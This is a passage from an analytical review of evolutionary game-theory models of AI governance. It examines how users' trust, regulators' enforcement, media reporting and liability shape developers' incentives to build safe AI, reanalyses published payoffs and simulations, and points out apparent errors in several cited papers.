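Alalawi and colleagues conclude that discerning users are essential to lasting trust. But users in this model can only trust conditionally or not trust at all. The baseline model also includes users who trust unconditionally, but this one omits them, so discerning users never compete with them.

Letting all three kinds of user compete changes the result. Write G for y + ε(1 − y), the average value of an AI product as a fraction of b_U. The payoffs are then:

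- Unconditional trust: b_U·G
- Conditional trust: z·b_U·G
- No trust: 0

Since z lies between 0 and 1, discerning users never earn more than both unconditional users and users who never adopt. When AI is worth using on average, unconditional users earn at least as much as discerning users, because they also benefit from products under lax regulators. When AI is not worth using on average, users who never adopt do at least as well as discerning users. For example, if half of developers are safe, 80% of regulators enforce and ε is −0.1, unconditional users earn 1.8, discerning users earn 1.44 and users who never adopt earn 0.

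A regulator's record doesn't show whether a particular product is safe, because developers choose safe or unsafe development once and then meet regulators at random. A product is just as likely to be safe under a lax regulator as under an enforcing one. Discerning users refuse products under lax regulators, so they miss out on products of average quality. Their refusals put pressure on regulators, but everyone shares the benefit.

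At TCC all regulators enforce, so discerning and unconditional users both get a payoff of 4. Unconditional users can therefore enter the population, and up to a point they do no harm. When every developer is safe, regulators do better by enforcing as long as the share of discerning users is above c_R/b_R, or 12.5%, so a small minority of discerning users could protect everyone else.

The share of discerning users tends to shrink when some regulators remain lax. If occasional experiments keep 1% of regulators lax, unconditional users earn 0.04 more than discerning ones. In a population that starts with 99% discerning and 1% unconditional users, the discerning share would then fall to 12.5% in about 160 units of time. With 5% of regulators lax, the same fall would take about 33 units. If regulators never experimented, the decline would stop early because the lax regulators would disappear.

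Below 12.5%, regulators gain by becoming lax. When fewer than a third of them enforce, developers become unsafe too. If ε is positive and there is no catch reward, unconditional users still earn more than discerning ones and the populations end up at TDD, as in the baseline model. If ε is negative, unconditional users lose money and their share falls. Discerning users can then recover, but to restart enforcement they must exceed 25% of users if everyone else trusts unconditionally, or 14% if everyone else abstains. Regulators pay to punish developers who sell to unconditional users, but gain no extra adoption income from those users by doing so.

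A related model shows a similar cycle when users judge developers instead of regulators. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), users who pay for media reports on developers compete with users who adopt blindly. Blind adoption spreads once the reports have made most developers safe, and unsafe developers then return to exploit it.

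Researchers outside AI governance have found the same tension. *Evolution of trust and trustworthiness* (McNamara, Stephens and colleagues, 2008) models players who can accept a partner unconditionally, reject every partner, or give up some payoff to look at the partner's past behaviour. Trustworthiness is profitable when players look, and unprofitable when they accept everyone. Looking is worthwhile only if partners differ enough in trustworthiness, so players have no reason to look when every partner is reliable. Players who look can persist in the model, but alongside a lasting mix of reliable and unreliable partners. This outcome falls short of the uniformly safe development expected under TCC.

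Credit rating agencies offer a parallel, as a kind of private regulator that itself comes under scrutiny. In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) model agencies that earn fees from the issuers whose investments they rate. Some investors see through inflated ratings, while others take ratings at face value. Agencies are more likely to inflate ratings when more investors take them at face value, or when a default would do less damage to the agency's reputation. Bolton and colleagues expect both conditions in a boom. They cite a study that found ratings of mortgage-backed securities were least accurate at the peak of the housing market.

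### Replies to the free-riding objection

Liability could make it unnecessary for users to judge the regulator. In the model of Bashir and colleagues, an unsafe developer pays a fixed penalty whenever a user adopts its product. The penalty can represent fines or legal liability, and it applies without a regulator choosing to impose it. Safe development is then stable whenever the penalty exceeds the cost of safety, even if all users adopt without checking anything.

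This reply preserves safe development, but it also weakens the claim that discerning users are vital. It works only if unsafe developers are penalized without anyone having to be persuaded to enforce the penalty. Injured users have a motive to sue that a lax regulator lacks, but they also have to notice the harm, trace it to the developer and win. If a developer expects most of them to fail at one of these steps, the average penalty it faces is much smaller.

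In the model as it stands, serious harm drives out unconditional trust but favours abstaining over discernment. A very negative ε can make AI not worth using on average, and discerning users then incur losses from unsafe products under enforcing regulators, while abstainers lose nothing. The second reply, that serious harm gives users a private reason to be careful, therefore fails.

The reply is much stronger if developers know which regulator oversees them. Suppose that all developers under enforcing regulators are safe and all developers under lax regulators are unsafe. Users can then tell from the regulator's record whether a product is safe. With 80% of regulators enforcing, a discerning user earns 0.8 × 4 = 3.2. An unconditional user earns 3.2 plus 0.2 × 4ε from products under lax regulators, which totals 3.36 if ε is 0.2, 3.12 if ε is −0.1, and −0.8 if ε is −5.

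Discernment therefore benefits users in this version whenever unsafe AI does net harm, and the benefit grows with the harm. A rise in lax regulation would increase the share of discerning users, whereas in the original model it reduces that share. The free-riding objection thus depends heavily on the random matching of developers and regulators, which is one of the less realistic parts of the model, since a company normally knows who will audit it. Even with fixed matching, unsafe AI remains a problem when it is worse than safe AI but not harmful on balance (a positive ε).

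Users could also get information about the developer directly. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) compares payoffs when commentators investigate regulators with payoffs when they investigate developers. If a product is unsafe even though the regulator enforces, only an accurate report on the developer keeps the user away from it. If such reports were free and ε was negative, following them would give users a higher payoff than unconditional trust whenever some developers were unsafe. The advantage would still disappear once every developer was safe.

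Users may not have to choose to be discerning, because information about who regulated a product could reach them by default. Alalawi and colleagues recommend registering AI models so that users can tell which evaluation belongs to which system. A simple mark on the product could then show whether a credible regulator had examined it.

Evidence from software licences suggests why the form of the information matters. Some legal scholars argue that a minority of careful buyers is enough to discipline sellers in a competitive market (the informed-minority hypothesis). Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tested this in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* by tracking 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. Because opening the agreement took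 almost no effort, Bakos and colleagues conclude that shoppers were deterred by the effort of reading and understanding it.

If only 0.2% of users were discerning, the share would be far below the 12.5% needed in the model, and c_R would have to fall from 0.5 to below 0.008 to sustain enforcement. The share could be higher for a regulator's record than for a licence agreement, because people may care more about the safety of an AI system than about contract terms.

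A clear mark would reduce the effort of checking a regulator's reputation, but the model already assumes that this takes no effort. Unconditional users still do better in the model because they accept products that discerning users refuse. A default would have to restrict products based on the regulator's reputation as well as display it. For example, an app store could refuse to list products overseen by lax regulators, or an employer could refuse to buy them. Since regulators respond to lost adoption, a few organisations that controlled more than 12.5% of adoption could replace a large number of vigilant individuals.

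Those organisations would need their own reasons to be strict. Bolton and colleagues include among their trusting investors pension fund managers, whose pay depends only slightly on how their investments perform. Rules that allow managers to buy only highly rated investments can make them even more trusting, because a good rating is then all they need. An employer who was required to buy audited AI systems, and bore none of the harm from unsafe ones, would have a similar reason to accept any audit that met the rule.

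## Simulations of finite populations

The replicator equation leaves out chance. Among 100 regulators, a strategy with a slightly lower payoff can spread by chance, and one with a higher payoff can die out before anyone copies it. Alalawi and colleagues therefore also analysed their game with 100 members in each population. Unlike the equations, this version gives the same long-run result whatever mix of strategies the populations start with.

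### From copying to a long-run distribution

An individual A who compares payoffs with a peer B copies B's strategy with probability

p = 1/[1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))].

Here f_A and f_B are the two average payoffs and β is the strength of selection. The formula is the Fermi function. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco took it from statistical physics in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (2006) to describe imitation at any level of noise. When β is 0, p is one half whatever the payoffs. When β is very large, people nearly always copy a peer who earns more and almost never copy one who earns less. Alalawi and colleagues set β to 0.1, which makes imitation very noisy. An individual copies a peer who earns 0.5 more with a probability of 51%, and a peer who earns 3.5 less with a probability of 41%.

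As in Ishikawa and Fontanari's simulations, copying alone eventually leaves one strategy in each population. The model therefore adds mutations, in which an individual occasionally tries a random strategy. If mutations are rare enough, each new strategy either dies out or takes over its population before the next one appears. The populations then spend almost all their time in the eight uniform states, from TCC to NDD, so the analysis can ignore the million or so mixed states.

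The next step is to find how likely a newcomer is to take over. Veller and Hayward (2015), in *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games*, point out that this is simple when each role has its own population. Payoffs depend only on the other populations, which stay uniform during the takeover, so the gap between the newcomer's payoff and everyone else's stays constant. Call this gap d. Whenever the number of individuals with the new strategy changes, it is e^(−βd) times as likely to fall by one as to rise by one. In a population of N, the takeover probability is then

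ρ = 1/[1 + e^(−βd) + … + e^(−(N−1)βd)] = (1 − e^(−βd))/(1 − e^(−Nβd)).

If d is 0, all N terms in the sum equal 1 and ρ is 1/N. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) uses this neutral case as the reference point for finite populations. Selection favors a newcomer if its ρ is greater than 1/N.

Each mutation is equally likely to occur in any of the three populations, so the probability of moving from one uniform state to a neighbouring one is ρ/3. These probabilities define a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. Its stationary distribution gives the share of time the process spends in each state over the long run, when the flow into each state equals the flow out. Alalawi and colleagues' results are stationary distributions.

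### One lax regulator among a hundred

Suppose that the populations are at TCC and one regulator stops enforcing. With c_R = 0.5 and unconditional trust, it gains 0.5, so βd is 0.05 and

ρ = (1 − e^(−0.05))/(1 − e^(−5)) = 0.0488/0.9933 ≈ 0.049.

This is about five times the neutral value of 0.01. Most lax newcomers still disappear by chance, but about one in 20 takes over.

With discerning users and b_R = 4, the lax regulator saves 0.5 but loses 4, so d is −3.5 and

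ρ = (e^(0.35) − 1)/(e^(35) − 1) ≈ 3 in 10^16.

The two strategies are still almost equally likely to win each comparison. But to spread from one regulator to 100, the lax strategy has to win many more comparisons than it loses, and its small disadvantage compounds over those comparisons.

The same formula gives the share of time spent in each state of a cycle. With unconditional trust, ε = 0.2 and a catch payment b_fo of 2, the populations move from TCC to TCD, then to TDD, TDC and back to TCC. The first two moves each have a payoff gain of 0.5 and a takeover probability of 0.049, and the other two each have a gain of 1 and a probability of 0.095. The populations wait about twice as long for the less likely moves, so they spend about 33% of the time in each of TCC and TCD, and about 17% in each of TDD and TDC.

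### Cheap and expensive enforcement

The table gives long-run shares calculated from the published payoffs, with β = 0.1 and 100 members in each population. Each entry gives the share of meetings in which a user adopts AI, followed by the share of developers who are safe.

| c_R | ε | User trust | No catch payment | Catch payment of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | Unconditional | Over 99%, 1% | Over 99%, 66% |
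| 0.5 | −0.1 | Unconditional | 3%, 1% | 7%, 5% |
| 0.5 | Either | Conditional | Over 99%, over 99% | Over 99%, over 99% |
| 5 | 0.2 | Unconditional | Over 99%, 1% | Over 99%, 1% |
| 5 | −0.1 | Unconditional | 3%, 1% | 3%, 1% |
| 5 | 0.2 | Conditional | Under 1%, 1% | 22%, 32% |
| 5 | −0.1 | Conditional | Under 1%, 1% | 13%, 20% |

When the cost of enforcement is low, the figures agree with what Alalawi and colleagues report. If users trust unconditionally and ε is positive, they adopt AI whether or not regulators do their job. Low catch rewards leave the populations at TDD, and higher ones produce a mixture of states that includes TCC. If ε is negative, Alalawi and colleagues find that trust does not evolve at any catch reward they tried. Conditional trust leads to TCC for both signs of ε, with or without a reward.

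When enforcement costs 5, a payment of 2 has no effect under unconditional trust, because a regulator needs more than 5.5 per catch to cover its costs. Conditional trust does not lead to safe development either. Alalawi and colleagues report a cycle through TCC, TCD, TDD and TDC once the catch reward is high enough, but only for the less risky technology. They say that trust, regulation and safety never emerge when ε is negative. The calculation supports this for unconditional trust, but gives 13% adoption with discerning users and a payment of 2.

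As in the equations, conditional trust lowers adoption when enforcement is expensive and unsafe AI is still useful. With ε = 0.2, a catch payment of 2 raises discerning users' average payoff from almost nothing to about 0.5, still below the 0.8 that unconditional users earn. Users stay away because the regulators have bad reputations, even though the products would have benefited them. Alalawi and colleagues instead attribute the drop in adoption to regulators restricting access to AI they deem unsafe, but the regulators in this state are mostly lax and have not examined anything. Whether lower adoption is a bad outcome also depends on who else unsafe AI affects, since ε counts only the user's own gain or loss.

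Without a catch payment, the populations spend about half their time in NDD and half in TDD. T stands for a discerning user here, so nobody adopts in either state, although the codes can suggest otherwise. Buscemi and colleagues summarise this case as NDD, which describes what users do.

### Where the simulations and the equations part

The simulation and the equations both lead to TDD or NDD when regulators have no reward and users trust unconditionally. Both also produce a cycle when regulators get a reward for catching unsafe developers and ε is positive, with developers safe about two thirds of the time. But regulators enforce half the time in the simulation and a third of the time in the equations.

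A larger penalty leaves average safety unchanged in the equations, but in the simulation, raising the penalty u from 1.5 to 15 increases the safe share from 66% to 78%. Only one population changes at a time in the simulation, so regulators cannot reduce enforcement while developers are becoming safe. A larger penalty therefore shortens the period in which all developers are unsafe and all regulators enforce.

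The two methods' results differ most for harmful AI with a catch reward. With ε = −0.1, the equations lead to a lasting cycle from some starting mixes and to NDD from others, while the simulation spends 91% of its time in NDD. Users face a mixture of safe and unsafe products in the equations, whereas in the simulation all developers are safe for a while and then all are unsafe, and users can leave during the unsafe phase.

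At TDD, a regulator who starts to enforce has a 0.095 chance of taking over, and a user who abandons AI has a 0.040 chance, so users leave first about 30% of the time. They have another 30% chance of leaving at TDC, before developers become safe, so adoption collapses in about half of all laps. Adoption is much harder to restart, because a user who adopts AI at NDD has only a 0.0008 chance of taking over.

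With conditional trust, the equations and the simulation disagree in the opposite direction. When few users are discerning, the populations can stay stuck without enforcement under the equations, but in the simulation they escape by chance. While every regulator is lax, a single discerning user's strategy has a 1% chance of spreading through a population of users who never adopt, the same as under neutral drift. Once every user is discerning, regulators gain by enforcing, and developers usually follow.

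### How rare, how strong, how large

Escape by chance can be extremely slow. With ε = −0.1 and no catch payment, the takeover probabilities imply that about 150 discerning users must appear, one after another, before the populations get from NDD to TCC. The eight-state method also requires mutations to be rare. Under Veller and Hayward's rule of thumb, with three populations of 100 and a 5% risk of overlapping mutations, each individual can mutate at most about once in 600,000 rounds, where a round gives everyone one chance to compare payoffs. At that rate the escape would take roughly 900,000 rounds, or more than 70,000 years if organisations reviewed their strategies monthly. The stationary distribution shows that the populations would eventually spend nearly all their time at TCC, but not how long they would take to get there.

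Real companies and regulators try new approaches far more often than that. More frequent experiments keep several strategies present at once, which brings the populations closer to the mixtures in the equations. In *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations*, Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2006) found a critical mutation rate for a related process. Populations were mostly mixed above that rate and mostly uniform below it.

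Veller and Hayward think their limit could be relaxed for most games. They expect it to be far stricter when selection is strong and the strategies of two populations cycle in response to each other, because both populations can stay mixed long enough for another mutation to arrive. The strategies of regulators and developers cycle in this way under a catch reward, so the time shares for that cycle are less reliable than the result that lax regulators rarely invade TCC when all users are discerning.

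Increasing the population size does not make the rare-mutation results match the equations. With 1,000 users instead of 100, the probability that one adopter takes over at NDD falls from 8 in 10,000 to about 2 in 10^19, so harmful AI is even less likely to become established. The equations apply when a population is large and all its strategies are already present, whereas the eight-state method assumes that new strategies appear one at a time, however large the population is.

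Chance matters more in small populations, such as that of frontier developers. With ten regulators at TCC, the strategy of a single lax regulator spreads to all ten with probability 12% under unconditional trust and 1.3% under conditional trust, compared with 10% under neutral drift. Conditional trust still protects enforcement, but much less reliably than in a population of 100.

Weaker selection has a similar effect. If β is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the probability that a lax regulator takes over from 99 enforcing ones under conditional trust rises from 3 in 10^16 to about 1 in 900. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco derive the replicator equation from weak selection in a large population, whereas the preprint describes it as the case of infinitely strong selection. Under infinitely strong selection, a strategy with a tiny payoff advantage would spread as fast as one with a huge advantage, but in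 the replicator equation a larger advantage makes it spread faster.

### Beyond noise

Tests like these show whether a result holds despite mistakes and chance. Buscemi and colleagues note that stochastic models of this kind have helped explain how people behave in controlled experiments. This gives some support to the copying rule, but it cannot show that a model includes the right strategies or payoffs.

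The results for conditional trust depend heavily on which strategies the model includes. Suppose that users can also trust unconditionally, that new user strategies are equally likely to be either alternative, and that enforcement is cheap with no catch payment. At TCC, unconditional and discerning users earn the same, so an unconditional user has a 1% chance of taking over. After that, a lax regulator's chance of taking over is 4.9% instead of 3 in 10^16. The calculated long-run share of safe developers falls from over 99% to about 1% when ε is 0.2, and to just under 60% when ε is −0.1.

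The payoffs matter just as much. If a regulator at TCC lost only a tenth of its income of 4 by becoming lax, perhaps because most of its funding came from a fixed government budget, it would still gain 0.1 overall. A lax regulator's probability of taking over would then be 1.6%, above the neutral value.

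## Models in which the media inform users

Conditional trust works only if users know which regulators enforce the rules. Alalawi and colleagues assume that users learn this without effort or error. In practice, most people would have to rely on a source such as a newspaper, which may also have reasons not to check carefully.

Balabanova and colleagues add a fourth population, the "commentariat" of journalists and other opinion leaders. They posted the model as a preprint in 2025 and published it in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* in April 2026. A commentator either investigates, which costs c_I and always gives the right answer, or guesses, which costs nothing and gives the wrong answer with probability p_w. Users either follow the commentator's recommendation or never adopt AI.

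The model has two versions. In the first, commentators investigate developers and recommend safe products. In the second, they investigate regulators and recommend products whose regulator enforces the rules. Commentators cannot choose which group to investigate.

### When honest reporting pays

A correct recommendation earns a commentator a reputational benefit b_I, and a wrong one costs c_w. If a user follows the recommendation, an investigating commentator gets b_I − c_I and a guessing one gets (1 − p_w)b_I − p_w·c_w on average. If the user ignores it, the commentator's reputation doesn't change, but an investigator has still paid c_I. When a share x of users follow recommendations, the gain from investigating is therefore

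x·p_w(b_I + c_w) − c_I.

When all users follow the media, honest reporting lasts if p_w(b_I + c_w) exceeds c_I. The condition includes the error rate, p_w, because investigating improves on a guess only when the guess would have been wrong, so a commentator who guesses well has less reason to investigate.

In their numerical examples, Balabanova and colleagues set c_w to 1 and p_w to 0.5, so a guess is equally likely to be right or wrong. When the cost of investigating (c_I) is 0.5 and the benefit of being right (b_I) is 1, the payoff from investigating is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 = 0.5 higher than from guessing. When c_I is 5, investigating is worse than guessing even if b_I is 5, because the difference is 0.5 × 6 − 5 = −2. Investigating would be better only if b_I exceeded 9.

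### Investigating developers or regulators

The next table shows when safe development is stable in each version. Each entry is the change in payoff for a single member who switches strategy, and all four must be negative for stability. The state tested has safe developers in both versions, with lax regulators when commentators investigate developers and enforcing regulators when commentators investigate regulators.

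| Who switches | Commentators investigate developers | Commentators investigate regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Commentator starts to guess | c_I − p_w(b_I + c_w) | c_I − p_w(b_I + c_w) |
| User stops following | −b_U | −b_U |
| Developer becomes unsafe | c_P − b_P | c_P − u |
| Regulator changes strategy | −c_R | c_R − b_R |

In the first version, safe development lasts without any enforcement as long as honest reporting is profitable and b_P exceeds c_P. An unsafe developer loses all its sales because every user hears that the product is unsafe. With the payoffs used so far, it gives up 4 in sales to save 0.5 on safety. The penalty u has no effect because nobody adopts an unsafe product, and a regulator who enforced would spend c_R and gain nothing.

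The second version also requires honest reporting to be worthwhile. Its other conditions, that u exceeds c_P and b_R exceeds c_R, are the same as those for conditional trust with perfect information.

When enforcement costs c_R = 0.5, both versions have a stable state with safe developers. A developer who becomes unsafe loses 3.5 in the first version and 1 in the second. If enforcement costs 5 instead, the first version is unaffected, but a regulator in the second gains 1 by becoming lax, and the state with safe developers is no longer stable. Media reports about developers therefore have a clear advantage where regulation is expensive, provided that investigating a developer costs commentators no more than investigating a regulator. But a company's internal safety tests may be much harder to obtain than a public agency's inspection records.

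In the expensive case with b_I = 5, commentators guess and neither version sustains safe development. Regulators in Balabanova and colleagues' model receive b_fo = 1 for each catch, so R = 0.5 if v = 0.5. This is too little to cover even c_R = 0.5, so regulators stop enforcing as well. With ε = 0.2, users follow the commentators' guesses, adopt half of the unsafe products and earn 0.4 on average. With ε = −0.1, they would lose 0.2 on average, so they stop adopting.

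### Errors in the list of stable states

The stable states that Balabanova and colleagues list in their text do not always match the eigenvalues in their tables. For the version in which the media investigate developers, the list includes a state with unsafe developers and enforcing regulators. The table shows that this state is unstable, since a developer gains 3.5 by becoming safe and a regulator gains c_R by becoming lax. The stable state has safe developers and lax regulators, so the last two entries of the state's code seem to be swapped in the list. The wrong entry reverses the paper's main finding about media and enforcement.

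The list also omits a condition for the state in which commentators guess, users follow, developers are unsafe and regulators are lax. Users stay in that state only if ε is positive. The list includes this condition for the other version, but the table has the wrong sign.

Safe development can also be stable when every commentator guesses, provided the guesses are accurate enough, but both lists omit this case. When guesses are about developers, a safe developer sells with probability 1 − p_w and an unsafe one with probability p_w, so safe development is more profitable if (1 − 2p_w)b_P exceeds c_P. With b_P = 4 and c_P = 0.5, this holds whenever p_w is below about 44%. When guesses are about regulators, the condition for enforcement is (1 − 2p_w)b_R > c_R, which gives the same 44% threshold with the low-cost values, and the expected penalty (1 − p_w)u must still exceed c_P. Guesses that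 are right 60% of the time could therefore be enough, provided that most users act on them. All the numerical examples set p_w = 0.5, which rules this out.

### Results in finite populations

Balabanova and colleagues also simulated populations of 100 using Alalawi and colleagues' method. When every commentator investigated developers, the populations settled at TCD, where T now stands for a user who follows recommendations. When every commentator investigated regulators, the results resembled those for discerning users, and TCC lasted across a wide range of values. They report an exception when c_R is 5 and ε is positive. But the condition b_R > c_R does not involve ε, so TCC is also unstable at that cost for harmful AI.

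When commentators could choose whether to investigate, honest reporting collapsed at low values of b_I and c_w, and unsafe development increased. The rare-mutation formulas roughly estimate the size of this effect when commentators investigate developers. In the cheap case with b_I = 1 and c_R = 0.5, developers are safe over 99% of the time if ε is 0.2 and about 97% if ε is −0.1. In the expensive case with b_I = 5 and ε = 0.2, they are safe only about 5% of the time.

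For harmful AI, the 97% result differs sharply from the result with the catch reward, which left the populations without adoption most of the time. Users who follow honest reports about developers never buy an unsafe product, so they lose nothing while they wait for developers to become safe.

### Who rewards accuracy?

These results depend on b_I and c_w, which Balabanova and colleagues treat as given. A commentator's reputation can respond to accuracy only if people eventually learn whether the recommendation was right. Suppose they learn this with probability d, and reputations otherwise stay the same. Honest reporting then requires d·p_w(b_I + c_w) to exceed c_I. In the low-cost case with b_I = 1, people would have to learn the truth more than half the time. A chatbot that gives bad recipes would probably meet this condition, but a model with a rare, hidden flaw might not.

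*Evolutionary dynamics of a four-stakeholder ecosystem for misinformation governance on short-video platforms* (Song and Song, 2026) shows what can happen when accuracy is not rewarded. Its model comes from outside the Teesside collaboration and deals with misinformation, so it offers a parallel to the AI model but does not test it. Media outlets choose whether to verify a story, platforms whether to moderate actively, governments whether to supervise strictly, and users whether to question what they see.

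With the baseline values, in the only stable state platforms are active, users are sceptical, supervision is loose and media outlets do not verify. An outlet in this state earns the same revenue whether or not it verifies, so it chooses not to, which is cheaper. Under strict supervision, outlets that did not verify would lose reputation, so they would start to verify, but governments save money by relaxing supervision. Users' scepticism does not change this because it does not reduce an outlet's income in the model.

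The cost of investigating, c_I, also depends on how many people share it. One newspaper report can inform millions of users, which makes the cost per user tiny. But people who hear the findings second-hand may never pay the newspaper, and generative AI adds to the economic pressure on independent media (Forum on Information and Democracy, 2026). Balabanova and colleagues recommend making developers and regulators more transparent as institutions, which would lower c_I without requiring anyone to pay more for news.

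In the low-cost case with b_I = 1, commentators benefit from investigating only while more than half of users follow their recommendations. The model has no users who adopt AI without listening to anyone, so the free-riding objection to conditional trust does not arise. If such users made up half the population, commentators would stop investigating, even though an honestly informed audience of just over 12.5% of users would be enough for developers to choose safety.

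### A choice between paid and free media

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues include blind adopters and remove the regulators to see what the media can do alone. They motivate the model with cases of companies changing their behaviour after bad publicity. Google adjusted its AI search summaries after one recommended glue as a pizza ingredient. Apple apologised and introduced an opt-in system after the *Guardian* reported that contractors were listening to Siri recordings. After an investigation by Vox, OpenAI dropped contract clauses that stopped departing staff from criticising it.

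These cases show that publicity can change behaviour, but not that it does so by driving users away, as it does in the model. The OpenAI clauses, for example, affected employees, not product safety.

Users in the model have four strategies: never adopt, adopt blindly, follow free media that give random advice, or pay c_I for media that judge a developer correctly with probability q. The media do not evolve. The baseline values are b_U = b_P = 0.4, c_P = c_I = 0.1 and q = 0.9. An unsafe product gives the user a payoff of −0.8, so ε is −2, which makes unsafe AI far more harmful than in most of the earlier examples. The payoffs to users are as follows.

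| User's strategy | Safe product | Unsafe product |
|---|---|---|
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 |
| Adopt blindly | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| Follow free media | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Follow paid media | 0.26 | −0.18 |

These payoffs imply that never adopting is the best strategy for users when fewer than 41% of developers are safe, following paid media is best between 41% and 82%, and adopting blindly is best above 82%. Following free media is never best, because it is the same as adopting blindly half the time.

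Developers respond only to users who follow paid media. Every other user is equally likely to buy from a safe developer and an unsafe one. If a share s of users pay for reports, the gain from safe development is

−c_P + (2q − 1)b_P·s,

which is positive when s is above 0.1/(0.8 × 0.4), or about 31%.

These two responses produce a cycle. When a moderate share of developers are safe, users turn to paid media and unsafe developers lose sales. Safe development spreads until most products are safe and the reports are no longer worth their price, so users switch to blind adoption. Once the share of informed users falls below 31%, unsafe developers earn more and become more common, until enough users have bought harmful products that paying for reports is worthwhile again.

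Once only informed and blind users remain, the method used for the catch reward gives averages over a cycle of about 82% safe developers and 31% informed users. Making safety cheaper does not change the share of safe developers, because users respond by buying fewer reports. Halving the price of reports to 0.05 raises that share to 88%. In this model, media alone can therefore keep most developers safe, but not all of them while reports cost anything, because users would stop buying reports if all developers were safe.

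### Cost thresholds and starting points

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues varied q, c_I and c_P, starting with equal shares of every strategy. Cooperation collapsed when c_I rose above about 0.35 or c_P above about 0.25, and it required more accurate media when either cost was higher. The limit on c_P is plausible because safe development could not be worthwhile at a c_P above 0.32, even if every user were informed.

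The limit on c_I comes from users' alternatives to paid media. Paid media have their greatest advantage over blind adoption and abstaining when two thirds of developers are safe. At that point, paid media earn 0.213 − c_I and the other two strategies earn 0. If c_I is above 0.213, some fixed mixture of blind adoption and abstaining earns more than paid media whatever developers do, so paid media are strictly dominated. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* states that the standard replicator equation eliminates strictly dominated strategies in the long run if all strategies are present at the start, and *Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2023) proves the result for games with several players. Without paid media, developers have no reason to be safe. Even with perfectly accurate reports, the limit would be 0.267, well below 0.35.

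One possible cause is an error in the equations. For each user strategy with share x_i, Correia da Fonseca and colleagues print

dx_i/dt = x_i(1 − x_i)(payoff − average payoff).

The standard equation has no factor (1 − x_i) here. That factor belongs in the two-strategy form, where the bracket contains the difference between the two payoffs. The version that Correia da Fonseca and colleagues published in the ALIFE 2025 conference proceedings has the same extra factor.

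Besides altering the speed of change, the error can produce a negative share of users. Suppose that 80% of users never adopt and earn 0, 20% follow paid media and earn 0.1, and nobody adopts blindly. The average payoff is then 0.02. The printed equations make the first share fall at a rate of 0.0032 and the second grow at 0.0128, so the two shares add up to more than 100%. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues calculate the share of blind adopters as the remainder, which therefore becomes negative.

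The simulation code may use the correct equation, in which case the threshold of 0.35 needs another explanation, such as averages that include a long initial period. The figures for starting points are also uncertain until someone reruns the simulations. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried 1,172,286 starting mixes, spaced 2 percentage points apart, and found that 38.6% of them led to a state with no adoption and only unsafe developers. In one pair of runs with c_P = 0.2 and c_I = 0.05, starting with 50% safe developers led to the cycle, while starting with 45% led to collapse.

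Both outcomes exist with or without the extra factor, but the exact split between them depends on it. The collapsed state is stable under either equation because a user who starts to adopt or to pay for reports loses money, and so does a developer who becomes safe. Even a correct split would not give the probability of collapse, because it counts every starting mix equally, while a new market is more likely to start with some mixes than with others.

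The reported cooperation rate, averaged across all starting points, is 0.54. This rate is the mean of the share of safe developers and the rate of adoption. It needs careful interpretation because adopting an unsafe product counts as cooperation. If every user adopted blindly and every developer was unsafe, the rate would be 0.5, nearly the same as the reported average.

### Escaping collapse by chance

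Correia da Fonseca and colleagues also ran agent-based simulations, which track individuals instead of population shares. They did 100 runs of 1,000 generations each, with 100 users and 50 developers who all started in the collapsed state. The populations consistently escaped that state and reached high levels of cooperation. These simulations use the Fermi function, so the error in the replicator equations does not affect them.

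Escape is possible because individuals sometimes try strategies at random and copying is noisy. With c_I = 0.05, as in these runs, paid media become worth their price when about 30% of developers are safe, or 15 out of 50. Chance can plausibly produce that many safe developers, but it would be far less likely to produce the same share in a much larger population.

The paper reports that its results are robust to different settings as long as β is at least 1 and the mutation rate is at least 0.1. But its main simulations use much lower mutation rates, 0.01 for users and 0.02 for developers. If the 0.1 limit is right, escape may require individuals to experiment in one of every ten updates, which is a lot for a company deciding whether to invest in safety.

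### Bias, conflicting sources and harm to others

Both models assume that the media are equally likely to misjudge safe and unsafe developers. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge that real outlets can be too enthusiastic or too critical, and that bias may be profitable. Developers' incentive to be safe depends on how much more often the media recommend safe products than unsafe ones. With q = 0.9, that gap is 80 percentage points. If an outlet recommended every safe product and half of the unsafe ones, the gap would be 50 points, and the informed share needed to make safety the better choice for developers would rise from 31% to 50%. An outlet that recommended every product would give developers no incentive to be safe, however many people followed it.

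Users in these models also listen to only one source. Several sources could help if their mistakes were independent. For example, the majority view of three such outlets, each right 90% of the time, would be right about 97% of the time. Outlets that repeat one another's stories would add nothing, and a user who paid for all three would pay three times as much.

Research on individuals' reputations suggests that disagreement about them can reduce cooperation. Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin (2021), in *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation*, model people who help others with good reputations, and find that a public institution that broadcasts reputations increases cooperation by removing disagreements. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* describes how cooperation can collapse when opinions are private, because refusing to help someone looks unjustified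 to people who think well of that person, and the refuser's own reputation suffers. This mechanism does not apply directly to AI products, since nobody judges a user for declining to adopt one. Conflicting reports would still make it harder for users to tell safe developers from unsafe ones, which would weaken the incentive to be safe.

The models' most serious omission is harm to people who are not users. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues give copyright violations, biased decisions about minority groups and political polarisation as examples of harms that their model does not capture. Media pressure works in the model because unsafe products hurt their users, who therefore have a reason to pay for accurate reports. If an unsafe product benefited its user and harmed only others, ε would be positive, and blind adoption would earn more than paying for reports whatever developers did. Users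 in these models would have no reason to act even if the media exposed the harm. Enforcement does not have this limitation, because penalties can reflect harm to anyone.

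## Models in which users pay to check

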